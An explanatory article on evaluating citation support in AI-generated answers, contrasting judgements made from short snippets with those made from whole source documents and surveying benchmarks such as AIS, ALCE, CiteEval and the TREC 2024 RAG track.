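# Snippet-level and document-level support when judging citations in generated answers

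## What it means for a source to support a claim

AI search engines and research agents answer questions in prose and attach citations, usually links to web pages. A citation encourages readers to accept a sentence on the authority of the cited page. A person or program has to check whether the page supports the sentence, and may have the whole page to read or only a few lines from it. The verdict can differ depending on which they read.

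Support is narrower than reliability, since a page can support a sentence and still be wrong. A citation can also fail before support is assessed, because the cited page does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses are fabricated, and warns that measures of support come out too high if they don't check that the page exists.

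### How an answer comes to carry citations

Usually, a system retrieves documents that look relevant to the question, splits them into passages, and gives some of those passages to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a version in which its software splits a supplied PDF or text file into sentences and passes them to the model with the user's question. A sentence is therefore the smallest unit the model can cite, though Anthropic says the model can also join neighbouring sentences into a longer passage. For web pages, each citation from Anthropic's *web search tool* includes only the address, the title and at most 150 characters of the cited text, or roughly one sentence.

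The *document* is the full text of the cited source, and a *snippet* is a passage from it shown as evidence. Snippets are used both when the model writes an answer and when someone checks it.

Search snippets can be nearly all the text a model has from its sources when it writes. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) traces how two agents handled the sources for 65 research reports each. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%). Claude Sonnet 5 fetched the full page for 34 of the 1,458 it cited (about 2%). In systems that divide the work among several agents, the one that writes the report can have even less direct access to the sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a report writer that draws on a plan, one-page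 notes from other agents and a numbered list of sources. The content of a sentence in its report may have come from a source's title alone.

### Claims, judges and entailment

A *claim* is a statement in the generated answer that a reader can check against a source. One sentence often contains several claims. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) takes the sentence that in 2010 Barack Obama was president of the United States and a father of two, and splits it into one claim about the presidency and one about the children. Each is an *atomic claim*, a single fact worded so that it makes sense alone. There is no natural point at which to stop splitting, since "In 2010, Barack Obama was a father" is also an atomic claim, and a source might support it without giving the number of children.

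The *judge* is whoever decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It used to be a trained annotator and is now often another language model following written instructions. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the judge is instructed to label a claim supported, insufficient or contradictory with respect to the reference text, and to treat a "page not found" message as insufficient. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has stricter instructions. The judge splits the claim into its factual parts and gives full marks only if the supplied sources directly support every part, including each important qualifier. Both papers require the judge to rely only on the text it receives. The amount of text it receives, called the *evidence unit*, is a separate decision that someone else has usually already made.

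The judge looks for something close to what linguists and computer scientists call *entailment*. Programs have competed to detect it in a series of research competitions that began in 2005. The guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), run by the US standards agency NIST, give the usual definition. A text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true". The reader may use general knowledge, but that knowledge must not establish H without T. Models trained to detect entailment, known as natural language inference (NLI) models, still serve as automatic judges.

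The definition has known problems. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues give the example of a man who enters a million-ticket raffle. A reader would infer that he most probably lost, but the text leaves the outcome open. Their revised definition drops "most likely" and asks whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring H. It also makes entailment relative to a group of readers. For New Zealanders, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he comes from New Zealand, but for many other people it does not. Two careful judges can therefore disagree about a citation even when they read the same text.

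### The "According to" test

The most widely used definition of support for generated text comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021), which calls the property Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. In its running example, a user asks a system for George Harrison's first solo album. The system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

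No source can support that reply, because it doesn't identify "he." The test therefore requires a *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was said. With that knowledge, a reader can interpret "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" but not "George Harrison was 25 years old," which doesn't specify when he was 25.

The judge turns the reply into a standalone proposition by working out its *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the truth conditions the reply had in the conversation but can be understood outside it. Here the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Some sentences have no explicature. If the system had answered "the band was The Beatles", a reader could not tell which band it meant, and the answer would fail the test at this step.

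Only now does the source come in. Let s be the sentence, c its context (the earlier conversation plus the time t), E(c, s) the explicature, and P the set of parts of some larger collection that the system offers as its source. Then s is attributable to P when E(c, s) exists, when it is a standalone proposition, and when a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence:

"According to P, E(c, s)."

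In the example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and says in the next sentence that his debut solo album came out in November 1968. Subtracting the dates gives an age of 25, so the reply passes.

Rashkin and colleagues turned this into two questions for human annotators. Annotators first say whether they understand the statement without seeing the source, because people who can see the source are tempted to use it to make sense of a vague statement. They then see the source and say whether it fully supports everything in the statement. The answer "late 1904" therefore fails if the source says only that the New York subway opened in 1904. Rashkin and colleagues borrow a journalist's standard, asking whether the source's writer would accept the statement as an accurate representation of the source. They don't count a statement as fully attributable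 if it misleads by leaving out important context. They also tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct.

The explicature restores the claim's context, and current systems do something similar automatically. The verifier in *DeepFact* (2026), for example, reads an entire generated report to work out what one claim in it means. But the definition doesn't specify how much context to include from the source. P may be a sentence, a paragraph, several paragraphs or a whole article. Rashkin and colleagues used different sizes for different tasks: a single retrieved sentence for one set of conversations, a retrieved passage for another, and the full news article for summaries.

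The size of the source passage matters even in the Harrison case. If the Wikipedia paragraph is cut to its second sentence, it still gives the release date but not his date of birth, so it no longer supports the claim about his age. Real items in the same study had similar problems. One answer said that Ann Veneman had received an award in 2009. The source passage reported the award but referred to the recipient only as "she" and "veneman", and three of five annotators marked the answer as not attributable. In the guidelines' example about the Hero golf challenge, the passage says that "the event" will take place at a resort in the Bahamas but never names the event. Annotators are instructed to flag that item and drop it from the ratings. Much the same defect therefore lowers the score in the first case but doesn't affect it in the second, although a few more lines of the source might have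 settled both.

### Two verdicts on one citation

If a judge rules on a claim and its citation twice, once from the snippet and once from the whole document, four outcomes are possible.

| | Document supports the claim | Document does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Snippet seems to support the claim** | Agreement: supported | **Snippet-only support** |
| **Snippet does not show support** | **Document-only support** | Agreement: not supported |

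A *verdict change* is a case where the readings disagree. The snippet judge either rejects a good citation (lower left cell) or passes a bad one (upper right cell).

The NIST guidelines have annotators read each sentence in its surroundings, and their examples show that context can either establish support or rule it out. For the claim that Lance Armstrong is a Tour de France winner, one candidate sentence says that a newspaper accused "the Texan" of doping during his first Tour win. The sentence counts as entailing the claim because the surrounding article makes clear that the Texan is Armstrong. A strict judge who saw only that sentence might have rejected it. For the claim that the Airbus A380 can carry 540 people, the candidate sentence is "This plane can carry 600 people," but the sentence before it shows that the plane is a Boeing 747. Without that context, a judge who has just read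 the claim will easily take "this plane" to be the A380 and accept the sentence as support, since a plane with room for 600 has room for 540.

In both examples, the context determines what the sentence means. A document can also contribute separate evidence. The NIST rules allow judges to use context to interpret a sentence, but not as separate evidence. Under those rules, a sentence saying that a trial "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the defendant went to court that day, even if another text in the collection reports that he did. A document verdict is more generous because anything in the document counts. A study that shows its judge one sentence with the neighbouring lines for orientation therefore measures something between the two verdicts in the table.

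Annotators sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim even when they see the same evidence. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators judging attribution from identical sources agreed 88–92% of the time, depending on the task. A difference between snippet and document verdicts can be attributed to context only to the extent that it exceeds this disagreement.

### Why adding text can remove support

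More text can create support for a claim by supplying a name or a date. Less obviously, it can also remove support, though this cannot happen in classical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines the relevant property, monotony, as follows: if a conclusion φ follows from a set of premises Σ, it also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. A document contains every snippet cut from it, so if reading obeyed monotony, the document would support whatever the snippet supported, and the upper right cell of the table would be empty. A snippet judge could then miss support that the document provides but never find support that the document lacks, and it would always be safe to pass a citation based on a snippet.

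In ordinary reading, later text can overturn a conclusion that earlier text supported. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. A reader may infer that they are having a work meeting, then reconsider on learning that they are toddlers. That inference was always a guess, but Korman and colleagues show that later text can also undercut a plain statement. A children's book says "And the tree was happy", and the next line is "But not really." The first line is unchanged, but a reader who has seen both is no longer justified in concluding that the tree was happy. Later text can also show that a sentence was quoted from an opponent, held only under a condition, or described a result the author goes on to withdraw.

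Suppose a research agent writes that a drug halves relapses, and cites a paper. The snippet reads, "Patients who took the drug had half as many relapses as patients who took a placebo." The snippet alone supports the claim. But the rest of the paper explains that this sentence describes an earlier trial, and reports a new, larger repeat of that trial that found no difference between the groups. It would therefore be wrong to write "According to the paper, the drug halves relapses," even though the snippet describes the first trial accurately.

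Whether the document supports the claim depends a lot on the claim's wording. If the agent had written that an early trial *found* half as many relapses, the document would directly support the claim. A strict judge could still object, under the AIS rule on missing context, that citing the paper for the first trial alone misrepresents the paper.

A later contradiction does not always cancel an earlier statement. Korman and colleagues imagine a court deposition in which a witness says that she and the suspect were at a friend's house at 7:30 one evening, and later says that they were at the gym at that time. They hold that the transcript still entails the first statement, because the witness meant it literally and nothing marks it as withdrawn. Classical logic doesn't help here, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. The relapse paper differs from the transcript because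 its authors weigh the two results and accept one, which is the one that counts under the "According to" test. The test has no clear answer when a document leaves a contradiction unresolved.

Real sources are often less clear-cut than the invented one. One report that Singha Roy and colleagues examined concluded that token-based image generators look more promising than designs centred on Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper on the token-based model Emu3, which reports that human raters preferred Emu3 to SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper gives Emu3 a lower score than SDXL on the GenEval benchmark. A snippet with the first result supports the report's conclusion, a snippet with the second counts against it, and a judge with the whole paper has to weigh both.

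The two kinds of error also differ in how easily a judge can notice them. When only the full document supports the claim, the snippet often has a visible gap, such as a "she" with no name or an age with no date of birth, and a careful judge can ask for more text. The sentence about relapses has no such gap and would read the same in a paper whose remaining text supported the result.

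## How cutting out a passage changes what it says

Software can easily check whether a quotation is exact. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) discards any quotation that does not appear as one unbroken stretch of the passage it cites. Before the system accepts a finding, a model acting as auditor must also confirm that it checked the context, that the scope matches, and that the quotations cover the whole claim.

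An exact quotation can mislead when the reader doesn't know what it referred to. An advertisement for the 1995 film *Se7en* quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman's phrase "a small masterpiece." Gleiberman was describing the opening credits, and he gave the whole film a B−.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 clinical questions to fourteen models and told them to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation from one of four medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. When the researchers had another model search the guideline sections that Claude had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. For nearly half of the claims, then, the missing support was in the source but outside the quotation. Some prompts call for even shorter extracts. The prompt in *Can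 LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) instructs the model to extract the smallest possible parts of a text that support a claim, and to avoid whole sentences unless necessary.

### Pronouns and linking words

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives the example of a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The accuracy of the extract "He eats an apple" depends on who "he" is. A strict judge who sees only that extract will reject the claim that John eats an apple, although the source supports it. A lenient judge may accept the claim that Jack eats an apple, because nothing in the extract rules it out. A bare surname causes the same problem, since "Johnson resigned" might seem to support a claim about any of several Johnsons.

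Words such as "but", "also" and "that's why" tie a sentence to the one before it. If a snippet begins "That's why the factory closed," a judge can confirm that the factory closed but not the reason. A claim that gives the correct reason then has document-only support. The opposite error occurs when cutting puts a different sentence before "that's why", so the snippet seems to support the wrong cause.

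### Misleading extracts in news summaries

Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted errors of this kind in *extractive* summaries, which software makes by copying sentences or parts of sentences from an article. They collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 extraction systems for each of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The copied pieces stayed in their original order. Two annotators independently labelled each summary with the full article in view, then discussed their disagreements about pronouns and links. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

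One of the articles, about Mount Everest, opens with the fact that most climbers who try to reach the summit fail, followed by "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The article continues, "That's why" a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system copied the opening sentence and the "That's why" sentence but skipped the lines about trash, so the army appears to be going because most climbers fail. Another system, which copied parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", so a reader would think they died collecting litter rather than trying to reach the peak. A third summary began with "But they do leave their trash", so readers couldn't tell who "they" were or what the "but" was contrasting.

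The study sorts such problems into five types. *Coreference* means that two or more expressions refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". *Discourse* here means the connections between sentences or their parts.

| Type | What goes wrong | Summaries affected | Does the article entail the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" refers to something different in the summary | 63 (3.9%) | No |
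| Incomplete coreference | A pronoun or such a phrase has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) | Yes |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment attaches to the wrong text and implies a false connection | 18 (1.1%) | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or sentence fragment lacks the text it depends on | 171 (10.7%) | Yes |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a biased or false impression | 79 (4.9%) | Yes |

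The shares add up to more than 30.3% because some summaries have several problems. The study counts a summary as containing misleading information only if both annotators applied that label, which they did for 79 summaries. At least one annotator applied it to 149.

When a summary has incorrect coreference or incorrect discourse, the article does not entail it, because the summary conveys something that the article does not. These two problems affect at most 81 summaries, about 5% of the total, so at least five in six of the flagged summaries have only problems that Zhang, Wan and Bansal class as compatible with entailment. They consider these cases less severe but still unfaithful in a broad sense. "He eats an apple" is still true of someone in the story, and "But they do leave their trash" is still true of the climbers, but a reader may fill in the missing context wrongly. The "According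 to" test is stricter about missing referents.

Automatic checks missed most of these problems. Two measures built on entailment, FactCC and DAE, correlated with the annotators' overall judgements at only 0.11 and 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. FactCC's developers had trained it on examples in which every sentence copied from the source was labelled faithful. ExtEval, a new measure that Zhang, Wan and Bansal designed for extracts, reached 0.54.

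The 30.3% is an average across systems that cut text in very different ways. A system that copied the first three sentences averaged 0.05 problem types per summary. The worst system, which assembled parts of sentences to match a human-written summary as closely as possible, averaged 1.04. All 16 systems date from 2022 or earlier, and they chose text for its importance to the article, whereas a citation system chooses text to support a claim. The main study covers only news. The researchers also checked 23 summaries of medical papers and found the same four coreference and discourse types, mostly incomplete coreference, but the sample is too small to give a rate.

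### From a summary to a single snippet

The summaries join several extracts, and Zhang, Wan and Bansal point out that wrong referents and false connections arise only between the joined pieces. A snippet that is one unbroken passage therefore can't have these errors. It can still have the incomplete types, because it can begin with "But" or "She" and leave out the earlier text that the word depends on.

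The incorrect types can return when the evidence for one claim comes in several pieces. *Verifiable by Construction* accepts quotations with an ellipsis in the middle and lets several quotations support one sentence. The prompt for the smallest possible extracts also allows more than one extract. Even with a single unbroken snippet, the judge also reads the claim and can take the wrong referent from it, as in the NIST example of "this plane".

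The 30.3% rate does not carry over to citation snippets. A summary made of several extracts can mislead in more places than one snippet can. More importantly, the annotators asked whether the summary could mislead anyone about anything, whereas a citation judge asks about one claim. In a CNN report on a $1.6 billion penalty that California's utilities regulator imposed on the gas company PG&E, one sentence attributes the company's customer numbers to "its website". One summary put that sentence directly after a sentence about the regulator's order, so "its" could refer to either body. The ambiguity matters for a claim about who published the numbers, but not for a claim about how many customers PG&E has.

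### Missing dates, populations and conditions

Even a complete sentence with no unclear pronouns can omit limits that its author stated elsewhere. Research papers often describe the patients, treatment and period once, then report the results in short sentences that don't repeat these details. *FindLink* (2026) uses the term *boundary error* for a conclusion that extends beyond the population, intervention, endpoint (the outcome measured) or study setting that the source supports.

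A judge shown only the snippet can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a claim, depending on what the claim says. If the claim includes a detail that the snippet lacks, the judge will reject it even when the detail appears elsewhere in the document. For example, one answer from Claude Opus 5 recommends low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, but the attached quotation gives only the dose and the purpose. If the claim is broader than the document allows and the snippet omits the limit, the claim will seem supported. A recommendation for patients with diabetes can then pass as a recommendation for everyone.

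*Verifiable by Construction* calls this second error *scope inflation* and found only 3 to 12 cases per model, compared with 87 to 387 cases in which the claim contained details missing from the quotation. But the judge saw only the question, the claim and the quotations. If a model had left the words "in patients with diabetes" out of its quotation, the judge could not have known that the claim was too broad. The low count is therefore poor evidence that scope errors hidden by the cut are rare.

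Researchers who check scientific claims against paper abstracts ran into this problem early. Many of their systems picked out evidence sentences and then judged the claim from those sentences alone. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that errors in giving drugs through a peripheral IV line are most common with bolus doses, which staff give all at once. The evidence sentence reads "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses." Only the abstract's statement of objectives shows that the study was about intravenous drugs.

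An annotator checked 128 pairs of claims and abstracts from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims. In 46 pairs (36%), the evidence sentences justified the verdict only when read with the rest of the abstract. This count leaves out undefined abbreviations, which a stricter reader might also treat as missing context.

Wadden and colleagues then tested three versions of a model on the 82 self-contained cases and the 46 context-dependent ones. They scored each version by F1, which combines precision (the share of its verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of the right verdicts that it finds).

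| Version of the model | F1, self-contained | F1, context-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole abstract in training and testing | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Reads only evidence sentences in training and testing | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Learns from whole abstracts, then sees only selected sentences | 68.7 | 23.1 |

The score in the bottom row collapses because the model withheld most verdicts, and it was mostly right to do so. On the context-dependent cases, it found only 13% of the verdicts, but every verdict it gave was correct. It had learned to recognize sufficient evidence, and the selected sentences did not provide enough. The model trained on evidence sentences alone kept giving verdicts, and Wadden and colleagues conclude that it had learned to decide on insufficient evidence. A judge can therefore score well on snippets partly by guessing what the missing text said. The result rests on 46 cases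 and small models from 2021, so the exact sizes of the drops matter less than the contrast between the models.

In another of their checks, a second expert independently annotated 151 pairs. The two experts' verdicts on the abstracts matched with an F1 of 89.1, but this fell to 67.4 when they also had to pick the same evidence sentences. Two people who agree about a document may therefore cut different snippets from it, and a snippet judge may reach different verdicts on those snippets.

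An abstract is a shortened version of a paper, and *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that abstracts often omit experimental conditions, numerical results and limitations. Its system judges a claim from the abstract first and reads the full text only if the abstract is insufficient, which happened in 33% of cases. This can recover support that appears only in the full text, but it can't catch an abstract that wrongly seems to support the claim, because the system stops there. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, reads the full cited paper by default and has a "partially supported" label that covers shifts in scope.

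Human authors make scope errors too. *Med-V1* (2026), which checks citations in clinical guidelines, describes a guideline stating that exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The cited trial found no lasting benefit during those 12 weeks. If a snippet from such a trial mentioned an early gain without stating when it occurred, a judge could easily accept the citation.

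A claim can lose its limits in the same way when software splits an answer into separate facts. *VeriFact* (2025) examined 451 facts that a program had extracted from model answers and found that some had ambiguous terms, missing comparisons or omitted conditions. The program had also lost links in time and cause between sentences. If a claim and a snippet have both lost the same condition, they will match, and the judge will have no reason to ask for more text.

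### Views that the author reports, supposes or rebuts

Authors often write things they do not assert. If a cut removes "critics say" or "suppose that", the remaining words look like the author's own statement. For example, a system that looks for the shortest matching phrase could return only "the town will flood" from the sentence "If the dam fails, the town will flood".

A CNN article in Zhang, Wan and Bansal's study says that "early news reports" had described the Busby sisters, quintuplets born in Houston, as the first all-female quintuplets born in the United States. The next sentence corrects those reports, because a reader had sent CNN old clippings about quintuplet girls born in San Antonio in 1959. One system copied only "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The extract leaves out the news reports, the country and the correction, so it supports a claim that the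 article rejects. Zhang, Wan and Bansal class the error as incomplete discourse because the country is missing. None of their five error types is specifically for views that an author only reports, so their figures don't measure how often extracts misrepresent such views.

Unlike the Busby extract, some extracts keep a word that shows the author is reporting a view without endorsing it. Wadden and colleagues describe an abstract that refutes the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. According to one sentence, a higher risk of infection "was feared" with ibuprofen; according to a later one, there was no evidence to discourage its use. A judge who sees only the first sentence may lean towards accepting the claim, but the word "feared" gives a careful judge a reason to hesitate.

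Lost attribution mostly creates snippet-only support, but when the claim is about what someone said, the full document may support it when the snippet doesn't. For example, the article fully supports the claim that early news reports called the Busby sisters the first all-female quintuplets born in the country, but the snippet doesn't mention any news reports. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) addresses this problem by giving each piece of evidence from a fact-checking article a type, including one for statements attributed to a person or organisation and another for background or qualifications that a reader needs to interpret the evidence.

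### Corrections and exceptions elsewhere

The correction in the Busby article comes in the next sentence, so a slightly longer snippet would have included it. In other documents the decisive text is further away, as the repeat trial is in the relapse example. Contracts are useful for studying this because drafters often state a general rule in one clause and its exceptions in another.

For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements and had annotators judge 17 standard statements against each whole contract. Suppose one clause forbids the recipient to share confidential information with any third party, and a clause two pages later permits disclosure to professional advisers. On its own, the first clause seems to support the claim that the recipient may not show the information to a lawyer, but the contract as a whole contradicts it. A judge who sees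 only the first clause will also wrongly reject the claim that advisers may see the information.

Koreeda and Manning found distant exceptions of this kind in 7% of contract-statement pairs, but in 44% of contracts. They usually won't affect a check of one claim, but a report that makes many claims about a contract is much more likely to be affected. Non-disclosure agreements are also short by legal standards, and those in the training set averaged about 2,250 tokens (words or pieces of words).

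### A selection that leaves a false impression

An extract can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. CNN reported that Molly Schuyler, a 124-pound mother of four, easily won a steak-eating contest in Texas against teams that included football players and professional wrestlers. She ate more than 13 pounds of steak in 20 minutes. One summary in Zhang, Wan and Bansal's study kept the sentence about the players and wrestlers, the remark that the contest "wasn't even close", and the 13 pounds of steak, but left out Schuyler. Two annotators labelled it misleading because readers could conclude that the players or wrestlers had won.

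When a judge sees only a single snippet, the system has already selected the evidence by choosing which passage to show, as with the mixed results for the image generator Emu3. Even a judge with the whole paper may accept a narrow claim about the favourable result, unless the instructions include something like the AIS rule on missing context.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies judges that are told to give a separate verdict, "conflicting", when a claim is literally true but omits context that would change the impression it gives. The paper finds that language models use this kind of verdict less often than their instructions allow. A judge given only a favourable snippet is at a further disadvantage because it cannot see what the claim omits.

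Human readers may do somewhat better if they can see the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-written explanations, participants were fairly alert to evidence used out of context. The paper warns that such evidence could still be highly persuasive and may be harder to spot in longer or more complex documents.

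## What evaluation methods show the judge

Two studies can report the same citation score even though one gave its judge a hundred words of each source and the other a whole web page. Most studies calculate that score in roughly the same way, using two measures from a 2023 audit of AI search engines.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had crowd workers check the citations of four commercial search engines. They treat each sentence of an answer as one statement. Annotators first remove the few sentences that need no source, such as questions to the user or a system's remarks about itself. Everything about the outside world stays in, even "The sky is blue". *Citation recall* is then the share of the remaining statements that pass:

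Citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ statements that need a source

A statement passes if it meets the "According to" test with all its cited pages taken together as the source. A statement without a citation fails.

*Citation precision* scores the citations instead of the statements. Annotators label each citation as giving full, partial or no support. Let N be the number of citations in the answer and T_fs the number that fully support their statement. T_ps counts a partly supporting citation only if the statement's citations together support it fully and no single one of them does so alone. Then:

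Citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) ÷ N

The rule for partial support gives credit to answers that combine sources. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page that mentions only the first benefit and another that mentions only the second. Together the pages support the sentence, so recall is 1/1, and both citations count, so precision is 2/2. If the sentence also cited a third page that stated both benefits, the first two citations would no longer count and precision would fall to 1/3.

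Annotators here judge each statement against the whole web page. They also read the user's question and the full answer to work out what the statement means. They can mark a page as both supporting and refuting the statement, an option that a judge with a single short passage would seldom need.

Annotators with access to a page may still not read all of it. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes on each answer that had citations, including time spent rating its fluency and usefulness. Few people could read several web pages in full that quickly. The annotators had to paste in the sentences that supported their verdict, so many probably searched for a matching sentence and stopped when they found one. They could easily have missed a qualification further down the page.

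### A model that reads the joined passages

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures for ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions. The systems under test cite 100-word passages cut from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. Gao and colleagues chose this length because short passages are easier for people to check and more of them fit into the limited input that models could then accept. They note that Bing Chat cited entire web pages.

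The judge is an NLI model called TRUE. φ(text, s) is 1 if the model classifies the text as entailing statement s, and 0 otherwise. The recall of s is φ(C, s), where C is all the passages that s cites, joined into one text. A statement can have at most three citations, so the judge never receives more than about 300 words of source text.

TRUE answers only yes or no and therefore can't label a citation as partly supporting. ALCE uses a removal test instead. A citation c is irrelevant if it meets both conditions:

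- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement alone.
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other passages support the statement without it.

In ALCE, a citation has a precision of 1 if its statement passes on recall and the citation is not irrelevant. Both cycling pages would score 1, because the sentence loses its support if either is removed. Suppose the sentence also cites a third source that, like the first, mentions only cardiovascular health. Liu and colleagues' formula gives a precision of 3/3. ALCE gives 1/3, because either of the two cardiovascular sources can be removed without losing support, so both count as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives lower precision than human judges do when support is partial.

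TRUE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Because the annotators had read the same 100-word passages as the model, this shows that the model judges a passage much as people do, but not what either would have concluded from the whole page. If the passage leaves out a qualification, both can make the same mistake, which raises the measured agreement.

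The judge may also receive less text than the method specifies. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which the joined passages were longer than the NLI model's input limit. Software may then cut off the end of the text, which may contain the evidence.

### What CiteEval means by "full sources"

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that support is too narrow a test of a good citation. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script may support the sentence, but a physics book would be a better source. A judge can't tell whether a better source was available without seeing the alternatives, so CiteEval gives its judge everything the system retrieved for the question, including uncited sources, along with the question and the whole answer. ALCE's judge gets one sentence of the answer at a time, so it would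 see "It establishes the concept of inertia" without the earlier text that identifies "it".

Xu and colleagues call this evaluation against "full sources", by which they mean all the retrieved passages, ten of fixed size for each question, not whole documents. In the part of the data that comes from ALCE, ten passages amount to about 1,000 words. The judge sees more sources than ALCE's judge does, but no more of any one source unless two passages come from the same page. In the earlier example of the relapse drug, nine passages from other papers would not show the judge that the cited paper goes on to report a failed repeat of the trial.

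CiteEval's judge also treats text beyond the cited passage differently from a document-level judge. If the missing evidence is in a passage that the answer did not cite, CiteEval's judge marks the citation down because the system should have cited that passage. A document-level judge accepts the citation if the evidence is elsewhere on the cited page.

To test their automatic judge, Xu and colleagues had people rate each sentence's citations from 1 to 5 after reading all ten passages. They then measured how well several automatic metrics correlated with these ratings, with 1 being a perfect correlation.

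| Metric | Judge model | Source text | Correlation by sentence | Correlation by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall (ALCE's method) | NLI model | Cited passages, joined | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| AttriScore, strict version | GPT-4-turbo | Each cited passage separately | 0.459 | 0.196 |
| LQAC recall | GPT-4o | Cited passages | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | GPT-4o | All ten retrieved passages | 0.731 | 0.668 |

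The extra passages are only one possible reason for the higher score in the bottom row, because several other things change between the rows. LQAC also uses only the cited passages, yet with GPT-4o as its judge it closes more than half of the sentence-level gap between AutoAIS and CiteEval-Auto. CiteEval-Auto also uses the same rating guidelines as the human raters, which penalise redundant citations and weak sources. The other metrics were not designed to measure these.

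The raters also marked down sentences that lacked a needed citation, which a judge can notice without reading much source text. When Xu and colleagues excluded sentences without citations, the sentence-level correlation fell to 0.469 for CiteEval-Auto and 0.227 for AutoAIS recall. By removing parts of their method, they also found that it helped to decide whether a sentence needs a citation and to propose better citations. None of their tests varied how much of a document the judge could read, so the correlations are not evidence for or against judging from passages.

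### Segments and whole articles at TREC

NIST runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests for search systems. One of its tracks covers *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and writes an answer from what it finds. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report on almost 11,000 human judgements of whether the "cited document" supports the sentence that cites it.

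In a footnote, the organisers explain that a "document" here is a passage. They divided about 11 million web pages into 113.5 million segments of ten sentences each, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long. Each segment starts five sentences after the previous one, so neighbours overlap by half. An average page yields about ten segments, so each covers less than a fifth of the page. The overlap ensures that any six consecutive sentences appear together in at least one segment, but this only helps if the system cites that segment.

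According to TREC's description of the data, each segment comes with the page's title, subheadings and web address, and the positions where the segment starts and ends. A researcher could use these to restore the surrounding text and judge the same citations again.

Systems could cite up to 20 passages for a sentence, but the assessors judged only the first because Thakur and colleagues had a fixed budget and preferred to cover more questions. The cycling sentence would be rated as partially supported at best, because the assessor would never see the second page.

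A citation scores 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations judged, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences. In Thakur and colleagues' example, one sentence has partial support, a second has full support and a third has no citation, so precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5. None of the three labels is meant for a passage that contradicts the sentence.

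These labels depended heavily on the judge, even for the same text. On 6,742 sentence-segment pairs, the human assessors chose "no support" for 35% and GPT-4o for 18%. They gave the same label to 56% of the pairs. Anyone who compares a snippet study with a document study therefore needs to check that both used the same judge.

Human assessors also make mistakes. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a shorter account of the same study, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) describe assessors who overlooked a directly supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. People who miss evidence within ten sentences will presumably miss more of it in a long report.

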